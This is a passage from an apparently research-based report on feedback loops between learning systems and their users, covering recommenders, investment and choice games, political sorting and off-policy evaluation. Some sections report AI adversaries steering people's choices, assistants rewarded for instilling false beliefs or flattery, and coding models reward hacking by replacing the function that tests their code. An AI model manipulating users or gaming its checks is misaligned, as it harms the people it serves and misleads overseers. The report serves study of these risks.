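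The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the volunteer received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an opponent that repaid at random. A second adversary, rewarded for making the players' total earnings equal, also built trust early on, but used the larger investments to reduce the gap between their earnings.

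A later test with people shows that such a large effect doesn't require a learned strategy. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote a rule by hand for the two-choice task, with the same limit of 25 rewards on each side. The target paid out in a regular pattern with gradually lengthening gaps. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only when they came back. The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure for the learned adversary. The manipulation also cost people money, as those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the others 24.6.

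That rule beat every other entry in a competition with 3,521 participants. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein organised the competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice shape behaviour better than psychological principles do (*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, 2025). A talk abstract about the results, *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), concludes that the mathematical models were the most effective. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues draw a different lesson, because their winning rule came from a psychological idea about people's attraction to patterns. The two conclusions may rest on different comparisons, since some entries fixed all their rewards in advance and others adapted to each person's choices.

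The volunteers had little at stake in these tasks. They earned a cent for each reward in the two-choice task and for each unit in the investment game, which came to a few dollars at most. The results show that modest control over when rewards arrive can shift real people's choices considerably, but they are much weaker evidence that a program could change someone's politics or persuade them to take drugs.

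### Have deployed systems done this?

The best evidence from a deployed assistant concerns what users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave a person with false beliefs, or in which the person handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

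The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted. These users often expressed regret. Users can give a low rating when they notice harm, but they usually don't notice that they have come to believe something false.

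These ratings show that an incentive exists, but they don't show that any system has learned a strategy from it. People who want an assistant to agree with them may give high ratings for other reasons, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The ratings also apply to whole conversations. The risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The mix of people giving ratings may have changed, for example.

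A company can also remove at least part of this incentive before it reaches the model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model had favoured harmful replies, as the users' ratings did, those replies should have become more common as the selection grew stricter. The rate hardly changed in either direction, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference in the raw ratings nor corrected for it. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

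GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared after OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward, is consistent with this pattern. Composer's unwanted habits are weaker evidence for it, because they did not depend on changing anyone's beliefs.

Williams and colleagues defend their use of simulated users by arguing that their main result requires only a small minority of real people to reward harmful replies, which the Claude ratings make more plausible. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the feedback came from evaluators rather than ordinary users. Simulated users may also become more common in training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of language models competing for audiences, note growing evidence that training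 on simulated users is promising. A model trained that way could learn to exploit the simulated users' weaknesses whether or not real people share them.

Newer tests directly measure whether models manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, because a model could use such tactics often with little success. But finding manipulation in a finished model does not show whether the model learned it from users' reactions.

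Evidence of user tampering by recommenders still comes mainly from simulations, such as the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans. The potential reward from tampering also varies greatly between systems. Target's carousel bandit counts only the next click and can only rearrange eighteen carousels, so changing a shopper's opinions would add little to its reward. The potential reward is higher for a recommender that counts clicks over many sessions, and for an assistant that writes its own replies and is rated straight afterwards.

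### Which parts were predictable?

Theorists correctly predicted that a recommender could get more reward by influencing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in 2019 that a recommender using full reinforcement learning might favour items for their long-term effect on the user. A causal diagram with arrows from recommendations to opinions and from opinions to clicks shows this incentive before training starts.

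The diagram does not show whether the agent will polarise people, calm them down or make them bored with everything else. In the simulation, someone who knew the click rates and the polarising rule could have calculated the best policy beforehand, and Q-learning is guaranteed to approach that policy with enough training. A real company does not know the equivalent facts about its readers. Williams and colleagues knew what their simulated users would reward but still did not foresee some results, including how poorly the filters would work.

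The best tactic also depends on the opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against a model of people and another against Q-learning agents. Each led the kind of opponent it was trained on to choose the target more than 70% of the time. When the opponents were swapped, the rate was only 55.2% for the adversary trained on the model of people and 58.1% for the one trained on Q-learning agents. Watching an adversary succeed with one kind of opponent would have taught an observer little about how to steer the other.

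People also differ in how susceptible they are to steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's behaviour in a two-choice task and in a task that required them to press a key or hold back. They found that adversaries changed where a person's preferences tended to settle, rather than steering each choice separately. But 36% of people resisted, mostly those who had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. A measure of each person's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility fairly well (correlation −0.60). An observer might therefore be able to predict who is at risk in a simple task, but only with a record of each person's behaviour before the manipulation.

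*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared leading language models in several simulated tasks and found that the most manipulative model in one task was not necessarily the most manipulative in another. A developer who had tested a model only as a salesperson would therefore have little basis for predicting how it would treat someone asking for medical help. The highest rates of manipulation occurred only with prompts that explicitly permitted it, which companies do not typically use.

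## What happens when users change in response to the system?

An agent learns from people's past reactions, but acting on what it has learned can change how they react. Its policy is then based on reactions from before the policy affected them. This can happen even if influencing users would not increase the agent's reward.

Suppose a video app has been showing each user two cooking videos a week, and users have watched 40% of them. The agent estimates that cooking does well and starts showing 20 a week. Users might get tired of them and watch 25%, or take up cooking and watch 60%. The agent can't predict which from the old records, because nobody in them had seen 20 cooking videos in a week. A million more records of the same kind would only make the estimate for two videos a week more exact. This problem occurred in the first HeartSteps trial, where people's response to suggestions faded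 over time.

An agent that keeps learning can correct its estimate of users, but each correction changes what they see and may change them again. A forecaster therefore has to predict the agent and the users together.

### When exposure raises interest

In the simplest loop, seeing something makes a person more interested in it, so the system shows it more often. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a loop runs away. They give each user a hidden level of interest μ in an item, which is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest by a fixed rule:

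new μ = (1 + k)μ + b

*b* is a constant drift, and *k* sets how strongly current interest affects the next change. If *b* is 0 and *k* is 0.1, an interest of 0.1 grows to 0.67 after 20 showings and 11.7 after 50, while an interest of −0.1 falls to −11.7 after 50, so two people who began almost indifferent end up at opposite extremes. If *k* is −0.1, both return towards 0. When *k* is above 0, interest moves further and further from the balance point, −b/k, unless it starts exactly there. When *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point.

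Real clicks are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also proved a version of the result that includes chance. If the system keeps showing an item forever, interest will eventually leave any fixed range, as long as it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest goes to one extreme for good if single steps are also limited in size and the average outward push never fades. Since nobody's interest is infinite, the result can also be stated on a bounded scale, where interest approaches one of the ends.

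Someone who knew these conditions held could predict that a user's interest would become extreme. But if the user started near the threshold, a few early clicks could decide whether they came to love the item or avoid it.

The team then simulated showing a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Two bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound rule, soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items, as did a program that knew the user's exact interests. That program pushed interests to extremes faster than the two bandit algorithms did, and random recommendations did so most slowly. A more accurate model therefore made the feedback loop stronger.

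Exploration had a mixed effect. Adding a little noise to the program with exact knowledge made interests become extreme faster, because the program found items that increased the user's interest faster than its first choices did. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. A steady supply of new items could stop it altogether for both bandits, since no item then had to appear repeatedly.

All this assumes that nothing pulls people back to their original opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that something does. Suppose a user's original opinion is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the app keeps recommending articles at 1. After each article, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion (0.5), the current one (0.3) and the article (0.2). A user who reads every article drifts to about 0.29 and stops there.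 In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, *k* is −0.7. Both models are plausible, but they give opposite forecasts from the same first few clicks.

### Clicking to train the feed

People also change their behaviour on purpose. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider users who limit the drift in their opinions by clicking less whenever those opinions have moved too far. The agent may mistake the drop in clicks for a loss of interest in the subject.

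*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested whether people act with the algorithm in mind. It defines a strategic user as someone who changes their behaviour, based on a belief about how the algorithm uses clicks, to get better recommendations later. Such a user might skip a video they would enjoy to avoid getting dozens like it.

CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which 750 participants used a custom-built music player. Participants told that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour in this way on real platforms. The survey answers are weaker evidence than the experiment because people may misremember why they clicked.

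Whether people click "like" depends partly on what they believe about the system. If a company announces that likes now count for more, people may click "like" more often even if their tastes haven't changed, and a model trained on the old likes will infer their tastes incorrectly from the new ones.

Steering a feed can also be hard work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides sensibly whether to open something but then can't control how long they stay. Suppose this user watches celebrity clips for 20 minutes and language lessons for 5, but values the lessons more. A system that maximises viewing time will favour the clips unless the user opens fewer than a quarter of them, because 20 × 0.25 = 5. Until the system responds, the user has to skip clips they would have enjoyed.

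Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the system's objective. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", can greatly reduce how far ahead they have to look. The model assumes the system already has accurate information about how users behave and responds perfectly, so the effort needed in practice could be larger or smaller.

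An agent may not be able to tell from clicks alone what kind of user it has. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a biased user with an unbiased one. Suppose the biased user benefits from half of the articles on a topic but mistakes a fifth of the useless ones for useful. That user feels satisfied 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time, as often as an unbiased user who benefits from 60% of the articles. If both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices have exactly the same probabilities, however long an observer watches. An observer can expose some biases by deliberately making an option fail and watching whether the user gives it up, but few companies would want to do that to their customers.

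### Choosing between systems

Users can also respond by leaving. Each system then learns from the people who stayed, so its training data depend on who likes it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could make AI models diverge politically.

The loop occurs only if people with different politics choose different models, their feedback makes the models diverge, and users then respond to the new differences.

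Evidence for the first link comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 people in the United States. They judged answers from four AI systems and later picked one to help them with questions, for which they were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one. 71% of people went back to a model they had preferred before. Some of this loyalty may not be political, since people also return to a brand they know or a model they think is good.

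For the second link, the team trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The training used the same 500 questions and candidate answers for both copies. The team then tested both copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

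Averaged over five training runs, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of questions when the team had removed the questions' whole subject area from training. For the other two models, the differences carried over to new subjects less strongly and less consistently.

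Some of these differences are probably chance, but the team did not measure how many by training two copies on the same audience. A smaller experiment gives a rough estimate. Using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team gradually replaced the separate feedback with feedback from the whole population, and the share of different answers fell steadily from 31.9% to 3.8%. By then both copies were learning from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably mostly noise. With gentler training, the copies of the larger Qwen model and of Mistral differed on 3.1% and 3.8% of questions, which may not be much more than noise either.

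The team then combined the two links in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models that started nearly alike. At each step, users tended to choose a model close to their own politics. Each model moved 5% of the way towards the average feedback from its users and 1% of the way back to the centre. With a fixed audience, a model following this rule ends up 83% of the way from the centre to its users' average position. If the pull back is also 5%, it ends up halfway.

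The models grew more different from one another, and so did their audiences. These differences almost disappeared when the team shuffled the feedback between models, so that each no longer learned from its own users. The differences also did not grow in some settings where users cared less about politics or models responded less to feedback.

This loop amplified small differences, but the result was still predictable from the models' starting positions, which correlated with their final positions at 0.974. An observer who could measure the tiny initial differences could predict which model would end up furthest left. Without that measurement, the final order would look random.

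The evidence for the whole loop is still incomplete. A 90/10 split is a stress test, and the feedback came from simulated users who all followed their party's typical view. Nobody has shown that the differences produced by training would lead people to choose one trained copy over another. A single model may also avoid the split by giving different people different answers. When the team told Mistral whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican, about a fifth of its answers changed.

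Some people already choose between algorithms directly. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that any user can add. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers and reports that people's behaviour shifted when they adopted it. But people probably add such a feed when they want to read more papers, so the feed may not have caused the whole shift.

### Two learners and no fixed target

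In each of these loops, both sides adjust to each other, which can make even very simple learners unpredictable. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player's move probabilities follow the replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the other player's behaviour, and nothing in the equations is random.

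A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the ordinary game a tie is worth 0, and the players' probabilities move in regular, repeating patterns around the equilibrium, where both would choose each move a third of the time, but never settle there. The team then made ties unequal, so that one player gained a small amount from a tie and the other lost the same amount. Ties are unequal in a similar way when two television channels compete for an evening audience and, if both show the same type of programme, viewers think one channel's is better.

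With ties worth 0.5 to one player and −0.5 to the other, some of the paths became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The team reports figures for five paths whose starting points differ only in how often the first player chooses paper instead of scissors. Those that began with paper at 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% were chaotic, and the one that began at 5% was regular. On the most sensitive path, a small difference in starting point doubled about every 11 units of time. An observer who knew the rules perfectly but had measured the starting probabilities slightly wrong could soon no longer tell what either player was doing.

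Each player's long-run average payoff was still predictable, even on a chaotic path, because it equalled the payoff at the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* adds that these paths keep returning very close to where they started. It contrasts these games with another kind, in which many agents learn in fixed steps to share common resources and chaos leaves them worse off on average.

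In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which learning reached a stable point shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. Real people don't necessarily reach a stable point either. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) watched groups play repeatedly in a laboratory, and the groups' choices kept cycling.

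### Exploration as a brake

Exploration can prevent chaos of this kind. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, first posted in January, study learners whose actions also change the situation they face next. By exploration they mean a pull towards equal probabilities, like the one in Q-learning with softmax. For a learner with two actions, let *z* be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and *D* the current difference in their long-term value. Then

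dz/dt = D − cz

where *c* is the strength of exploration. Without exploration, *z* adds up every past advantage and never forgets one. With *c* at 0.1, an old preference shrinks to 37% of its size after 10 units of time and to 14% after 20. To go on choosing an action 90% of the time, the learner needs that action to stay better by about 0.22, because *z* is then 2.2.

The team proved that without exploration, a group of nearby starting policies can stretch and bend but can never shrink to a single point at which the learners still mix their actions. It then simulated a game in which one player wins if two coins match, the other wins if they don't, and the roles sometimes swap. Learners who cared only about the next reward cycled through policies. When the discount factor was 0.95, the paths became chaotic. With *c* at 0.1, all ten starting policies led to both players choosing heads half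 of the time.

An equilibrium is stable only with enough exploration, meaning that *c* must exceed the rate at which the learners' reactions to each other amplify small disturbances. This may explain why other results on forgetting disagree. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, found that learners with fading memories could still show cycles and chaos, while *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* describes a game in which enough forgetting makes the learners predictable. In a second game, Geng and colleagues found that a moderate amount of exploration led every pair of learners to cooperate, but a large amount weakened cooperation again.

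Neither result transfers easily to a person using an app. Both assume that payoffs never change and that learning steps are very small. Geng and colleagues also assume that both learners explore equally, and that each estimates the value of its actions much faster than it changes its policy. An app's designers can choose how much the app explores, as the HeartSteps team did, but they can't choose how much the user explores.

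In the chaotic games, one side also wins what the other loses, whereas a walking app's goal mostly matches the walker's. Chaos also takes time to affect a forecast. If 100 decisions made up one unit of time, the 450 decisions of a HeartSteps user would last 4.5 units. Over that period, a small error would grow by only about a third at the fastest rate that Sato and colleagues report. Ordinary changes in the user's life, such as an illness or a new job, would spoil the forecast long before chaos did. The results apply better to rival platforms that keep adjusting to each other over years, although nobody has measured chaos there.

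### How large are the loops in practice?

Field data are mixed, as the early studies listed by Jiang and colleagues show. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues found that the films the website MovieLens recommended, and those its users engaged with, became less varied over time. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers. In 2016, Flaxman, Goel and Rao reported that online services were associated with wider political divisions between users, but also with more exposure to the side they liked less. Three studies of online news between 2016 and 2018 found evidence against echo chambers or filter bubbles.

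These studies are too old to show how strong the loops are in current feeds, and most could not separate the recommender's effects from what users would have done anyway. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) addresses this problem with a large randomised experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign intended to promote social good. People reacted to what the campaign showed them, and the recommender learned from those reactions and gave some categories more space in their feeds. As a result, the platform was more engaging after the campaign ended than before it began, which the paper counts as a backfire. Anyone who measured only the reactions during the campaign would have missed this effect.

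Feedback loops could exist even when the average effect is near zero, because loops that push people in opposite directions could cancel out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research with a similar pattern among teenagers, in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no difference for the rest. The paper also notes that media habits and media effects can strengthen each other without always escalating, because other parts of a person's life can weaken the process. A researcher who tests enough subgroups, however, will find some that appear affected by chance.

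### Telling the feed what to show

Until recently, most people could correct a feed only through their behaviour or a few menus. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram has topic controls for several of its feeds, TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter keywords, and Threads users can address the algorithm in a post.

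A written request is close to the low-effort signal in Shirali's model. Someone can ask for fewer celebrity clips without refusing three quarters of them for weeks. A request also gives the system information that viewing time can't. Trattner gives the example of a person who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest, but the feed may go on showing content about the illness.

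The loop continues despite the controls, because Meta combines the user's request with its existing signals. If someone asks for less disaster news and then watches a disaster video to the end, the two signals conflict, and the user can't tell which will count for more. TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject completely. Instagram also offers a full reset, but the system then starts learning from behaviour again, so an interest the user wanted to drop can return. Trattner argues that a request to pause a topic should hold for a stated time, whatever the user clicks on.

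European law requires less than this. The Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. Voluntary European Commission guidelines from 2025 recommend permanent resets and lasting effects from feedback, but only for protecting minors.

Evidence on whether written requests work is only beginning to appear. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes the Threads system, which checks whether a post fits a request before using it. Human reviewers agreed that 84 of the 89 posts that passed were exact matches. To find out whether requests changed behaviour, the team compared people's activity on their home feed in the weeks before and after a request. That comparison can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of whatever prompted it. A person who asks for more basketball in the week the season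 starts would probably have watched more basketball anyway.

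## What can be forecast or limited in advance?

The Threads comparison was weak because people chose for themselves when to make a request. An agent that chooses its actions at random provides better evidence, as long as it records the probability of each choice. Researchers can then use the log to estimate how a different policy would have performed without trying it on anyone, a method called off-policy evaluation. However, this random exploration makes the agent's next action harder to predict.

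### Estimating a new policy from an old log

The basic method is inverse propensity scoring. For a log of *n* rounds, the estimated average reward of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / pᵢ

where sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the context, action and reward in round *i*, and pᵢ is the probability with which the old policy took that action.

Suppose an app showed message B with probability 0.2 in each of 1,000 rounds, and B got 60 taps. A policy that always shows B gives it a probability of 1, so each of those taps counts as 1/0.2 = 5, and taps on other messages count as 0. The estimate for that policy is 60 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.30 taps a round. If the old policy had shown B more often to keen users, a plain average of B's results would be too high, but the weights correct for this.

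The estimate varies more when the old policy rarely took the action. Its standard error is about 0.04 in the example, but would be about 0.17 if the app had shown B with probability 0.01. The app would then have collected about three taps, each counting as 100, so one tap more or less would change the estimate by 0.1.

If the app never showed B, the formula returns 0 for a policy that always shows B, even if people would have liked it. Target's carousel bandit leaves such gaps because it makes no random choices. Large catalogues leave gaps even when the system does choose randomly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) describes a test with 5,000 logged choices among 7,339 items, too few to estimate each item separately.

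Researchers reduce the variance by adding assumptions. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction of the reward and applies the weights only to the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts 0.25 taps each time the app shows B, and by chance the app showed B 220 times instead of 200 and got 66 taps. The basic formula gives 0.33, although B's tap rate is still 30%. The model predicted 55 taps for those 220 showings, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.25 + 5 × (66 − 55) / 1,000 = 0.305. For ranked lists, *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) combines this approach with assumptions about how users read a list. One assumption is that users' reaction to each position doesn't depend on the others, so an estimate doesn't need data on every possible order.

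Assumptions can also make a wrong estimate look precise. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack compared several methods on about 10,000 logged impressions from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where the policy's true click rate was 0.420%. A method that relied entirely on a reward model gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excluded the true rate. The weighting methods gave intervals that included the true rate but were about 20 times as wide.

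Thumbtack's own log, by contrast, recorded five messages sent about equally often, so any policy that picks one message per user matched only about a fifth of the log. With correctly calculated intervals, the team could not show that any candidate reward would lead to a better policy than the one in use.

Delay adds another source of error, because an accurate estimate of a quick reward may be a poor guide to the outcome weeks later. In Thumbtack's follow-up test, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, although the messages were nearly tied by then, so this ranking is uncertain. Waiting for a slower reward also delays learning. In the team's simulation, an agent whose rewards arrived after 14 days had not settled on a policy after 60 days. Adding users would make the final estimate more precise but would not shorten the wait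 for the outcome.

None of these methods can foresee how a new policy would change users' reactions, as in the example of the cooking videos.

### Simulated users

A simulator can supply reactions to actions that no log contains. The usual method now is to have a language model play the user.

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked such forecasts against a real experiment in which a large Asian shopping platform compared two ranking policies on live customers. The researchers ran the same two policies on 10,000 simulated shoppers, using eight different simulators. All eight correctly predicted which policy would have the higher click-through rate, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real one.

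The closest simulator, which the team had designed, estimated the effect of the policy change at 0.71 times its real size. It predicted a shopper's next action correctly 32% of the time in single sessions. Another simulator was correct 31% of the time but estimated the effect at only 0.19 times its real size. Two simulators can therefore be about equally good at predicting individual actions, while one is much worse at predicting what a change of policy will do. The experiment compared only one pair of policies, so it can't show whether the same simulator would come closest for another pair.

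Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop-service tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The simulated customers volunteered complete information early, seldom complained about mistakes and gave higher ratings than people did. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found that 24 simulators behaved very differently from real users on coding and writing tasks, and that some of their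 behaviours did not occur among real users.

These errors matter more when an agent trains on the simulator. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that the agent may learn to exploit the simulator's quirks, and that small errors can compound. If a simulator overstates the daily growth factor of a user's interest by 1%, its forecast after 100 days will be about 2.7 times the correct value.

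A good simulator can also go out of date. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves that if the real system hasn't changed since calibration, no strategy improves on the simulator's best policy. After a small change, that policy is still nearly as good as the best fixed policy. But an operator who recalibrates with fresh data learns only about the actions the current policy takes, and learning about other actions requires trying them on real users.

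Simulators are more useful for finding possible failures than for estimating how common they will be. The simulated news readers and chatbot users described earlier exposed strategies that developers can look for in real systems.

### Is reward easier to forecast than behaviour?

Developers of language models can sometimes forecast how much reward a training run will earn. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the share of maths problems a model solved:

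R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing time so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

A hypothetical model starts at a score of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B at 1 and C_mid at 10,000 hours. The curve predicts a score of 0.45 after 10,000 hours, 0.55 after 50,000 and 0.57 after 100,000. As the example shows, a forecast can succeed late in a run because little of the gain remains.

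The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 graphics-processor hours of a training run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. Across three smaller runs with the same method, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02. These forecasts were for new problems of the same type as the training problems, and the team had chosen a method that trained stably.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts in two game environments for runs with up to 100 times as much computing. An Elo score, which rates agents relative to one another, was much easier to predict than the average game score.

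Forecasts are less accurate for a mixed collection of training runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first fifth of each run and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much smaller its error was than the error from repeating the last observed value. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, where the curve was usually a smooth measure of the trained model's prediction error, the best language-model forecaster cut the forecasting error by 66%. On reinforcement-learning runs, a different language model did best, cutting it by 43%, while the best conventional curve-fitting method in the main comparison cut it by only 13%. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

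Even when a model's reward can be forecast well, its behaviour can still be hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. When the team extended Qwen's training to nearly twice the computing time, the fitted curves predicted its maths scores well but its coding and planning scores less reliably.

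Training also changed how Qwen solved problems. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16. Some of these approaches may have been rare in the original model rather than new. The score curve doesn't show which approaches will become more common.

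Similarly, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a language model's average prediction error can be predicted before training, but that sudden transitions make its individual abilities harder to forecast.

Developers can make better forecasts if they already know which behaviour to look for. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding models that could earn full reward by cheating, for example by supplying their own version of the function that tested their code. The aim was to predict the first training step at which at least half of the answers would be cheats.

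One simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, cheating and other answers to each problem, and learns from past runs how a reward for one answer changes the probabilities elsewhere. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, it was used to predict the results of eight training plans for a model nearly seven times as large. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a forecast based on five real runs of the same plan.

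The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of onset, because a model that cheated more at first sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point. Four problem orders that the team chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. But the researchers had supplied the loophole and a way to detect it, so their method forecasts when a known kind of cheating will take over. It could not have predicted Composer's broken tool calls before anyone had seen one.

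### Limiting the actions

A fixed list of permitted actions makes the learned strategy easier to predict, because every strategy must be a pattern of those actions. But it also prevents the agent from discovering a better action that its designers left out.

Large feeds select items in two stages. In Smith (2026), *Improving the process for large-scale recommender systems*, the researcher Haruka Kiyohara explains that a first program, which needs little computation, filters up to billions of items, and a second ranks the few that remain. Designers could use the first stage to exclude whole categories. But if that stage also learns from clicks, the list it produces changes with the policy and is no longer a fixed limit.

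Even a short list of permitted actions can allow harmful sequences. The simulated recommender that learned to polarise people had only three kinds of news source to choose from. Designers therefore also need limits on sequences, such as a maximum number of messages a week. Such limits are easy to state for reminders but much harder for a chatbot's sentences.

### Limiting the probabilities

Bounds on action probabilities, like those in HeartSteps, limit how extreme the learned policy can become and make off-policy evaluation more reliable. If every action has a probability of at least 0.2, no reward gets a weight above 5. Thumbtack's follow-up test sent 10% of its notifications at random among five messages. This guaranteed each message a probability of only 2%, so a single reward could get a weight of up to 50.

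The same lower limit keeps the next action uncertain and reduces reward. If users tap A 40% of the time and B 30%, an agent that must send B a fifth of the time averages 0.38 taps per message, compared with 0.40 if it always sent A. The two-step trial also showed that two runs can still behave differently when bounds are in place.

For language models, developers can penalise departures from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes

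E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each reply *y* a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. Suppose one kind of reply has a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. Its probability rises to 0.7% if β is 0.5, and to 96% if β is 0.1.

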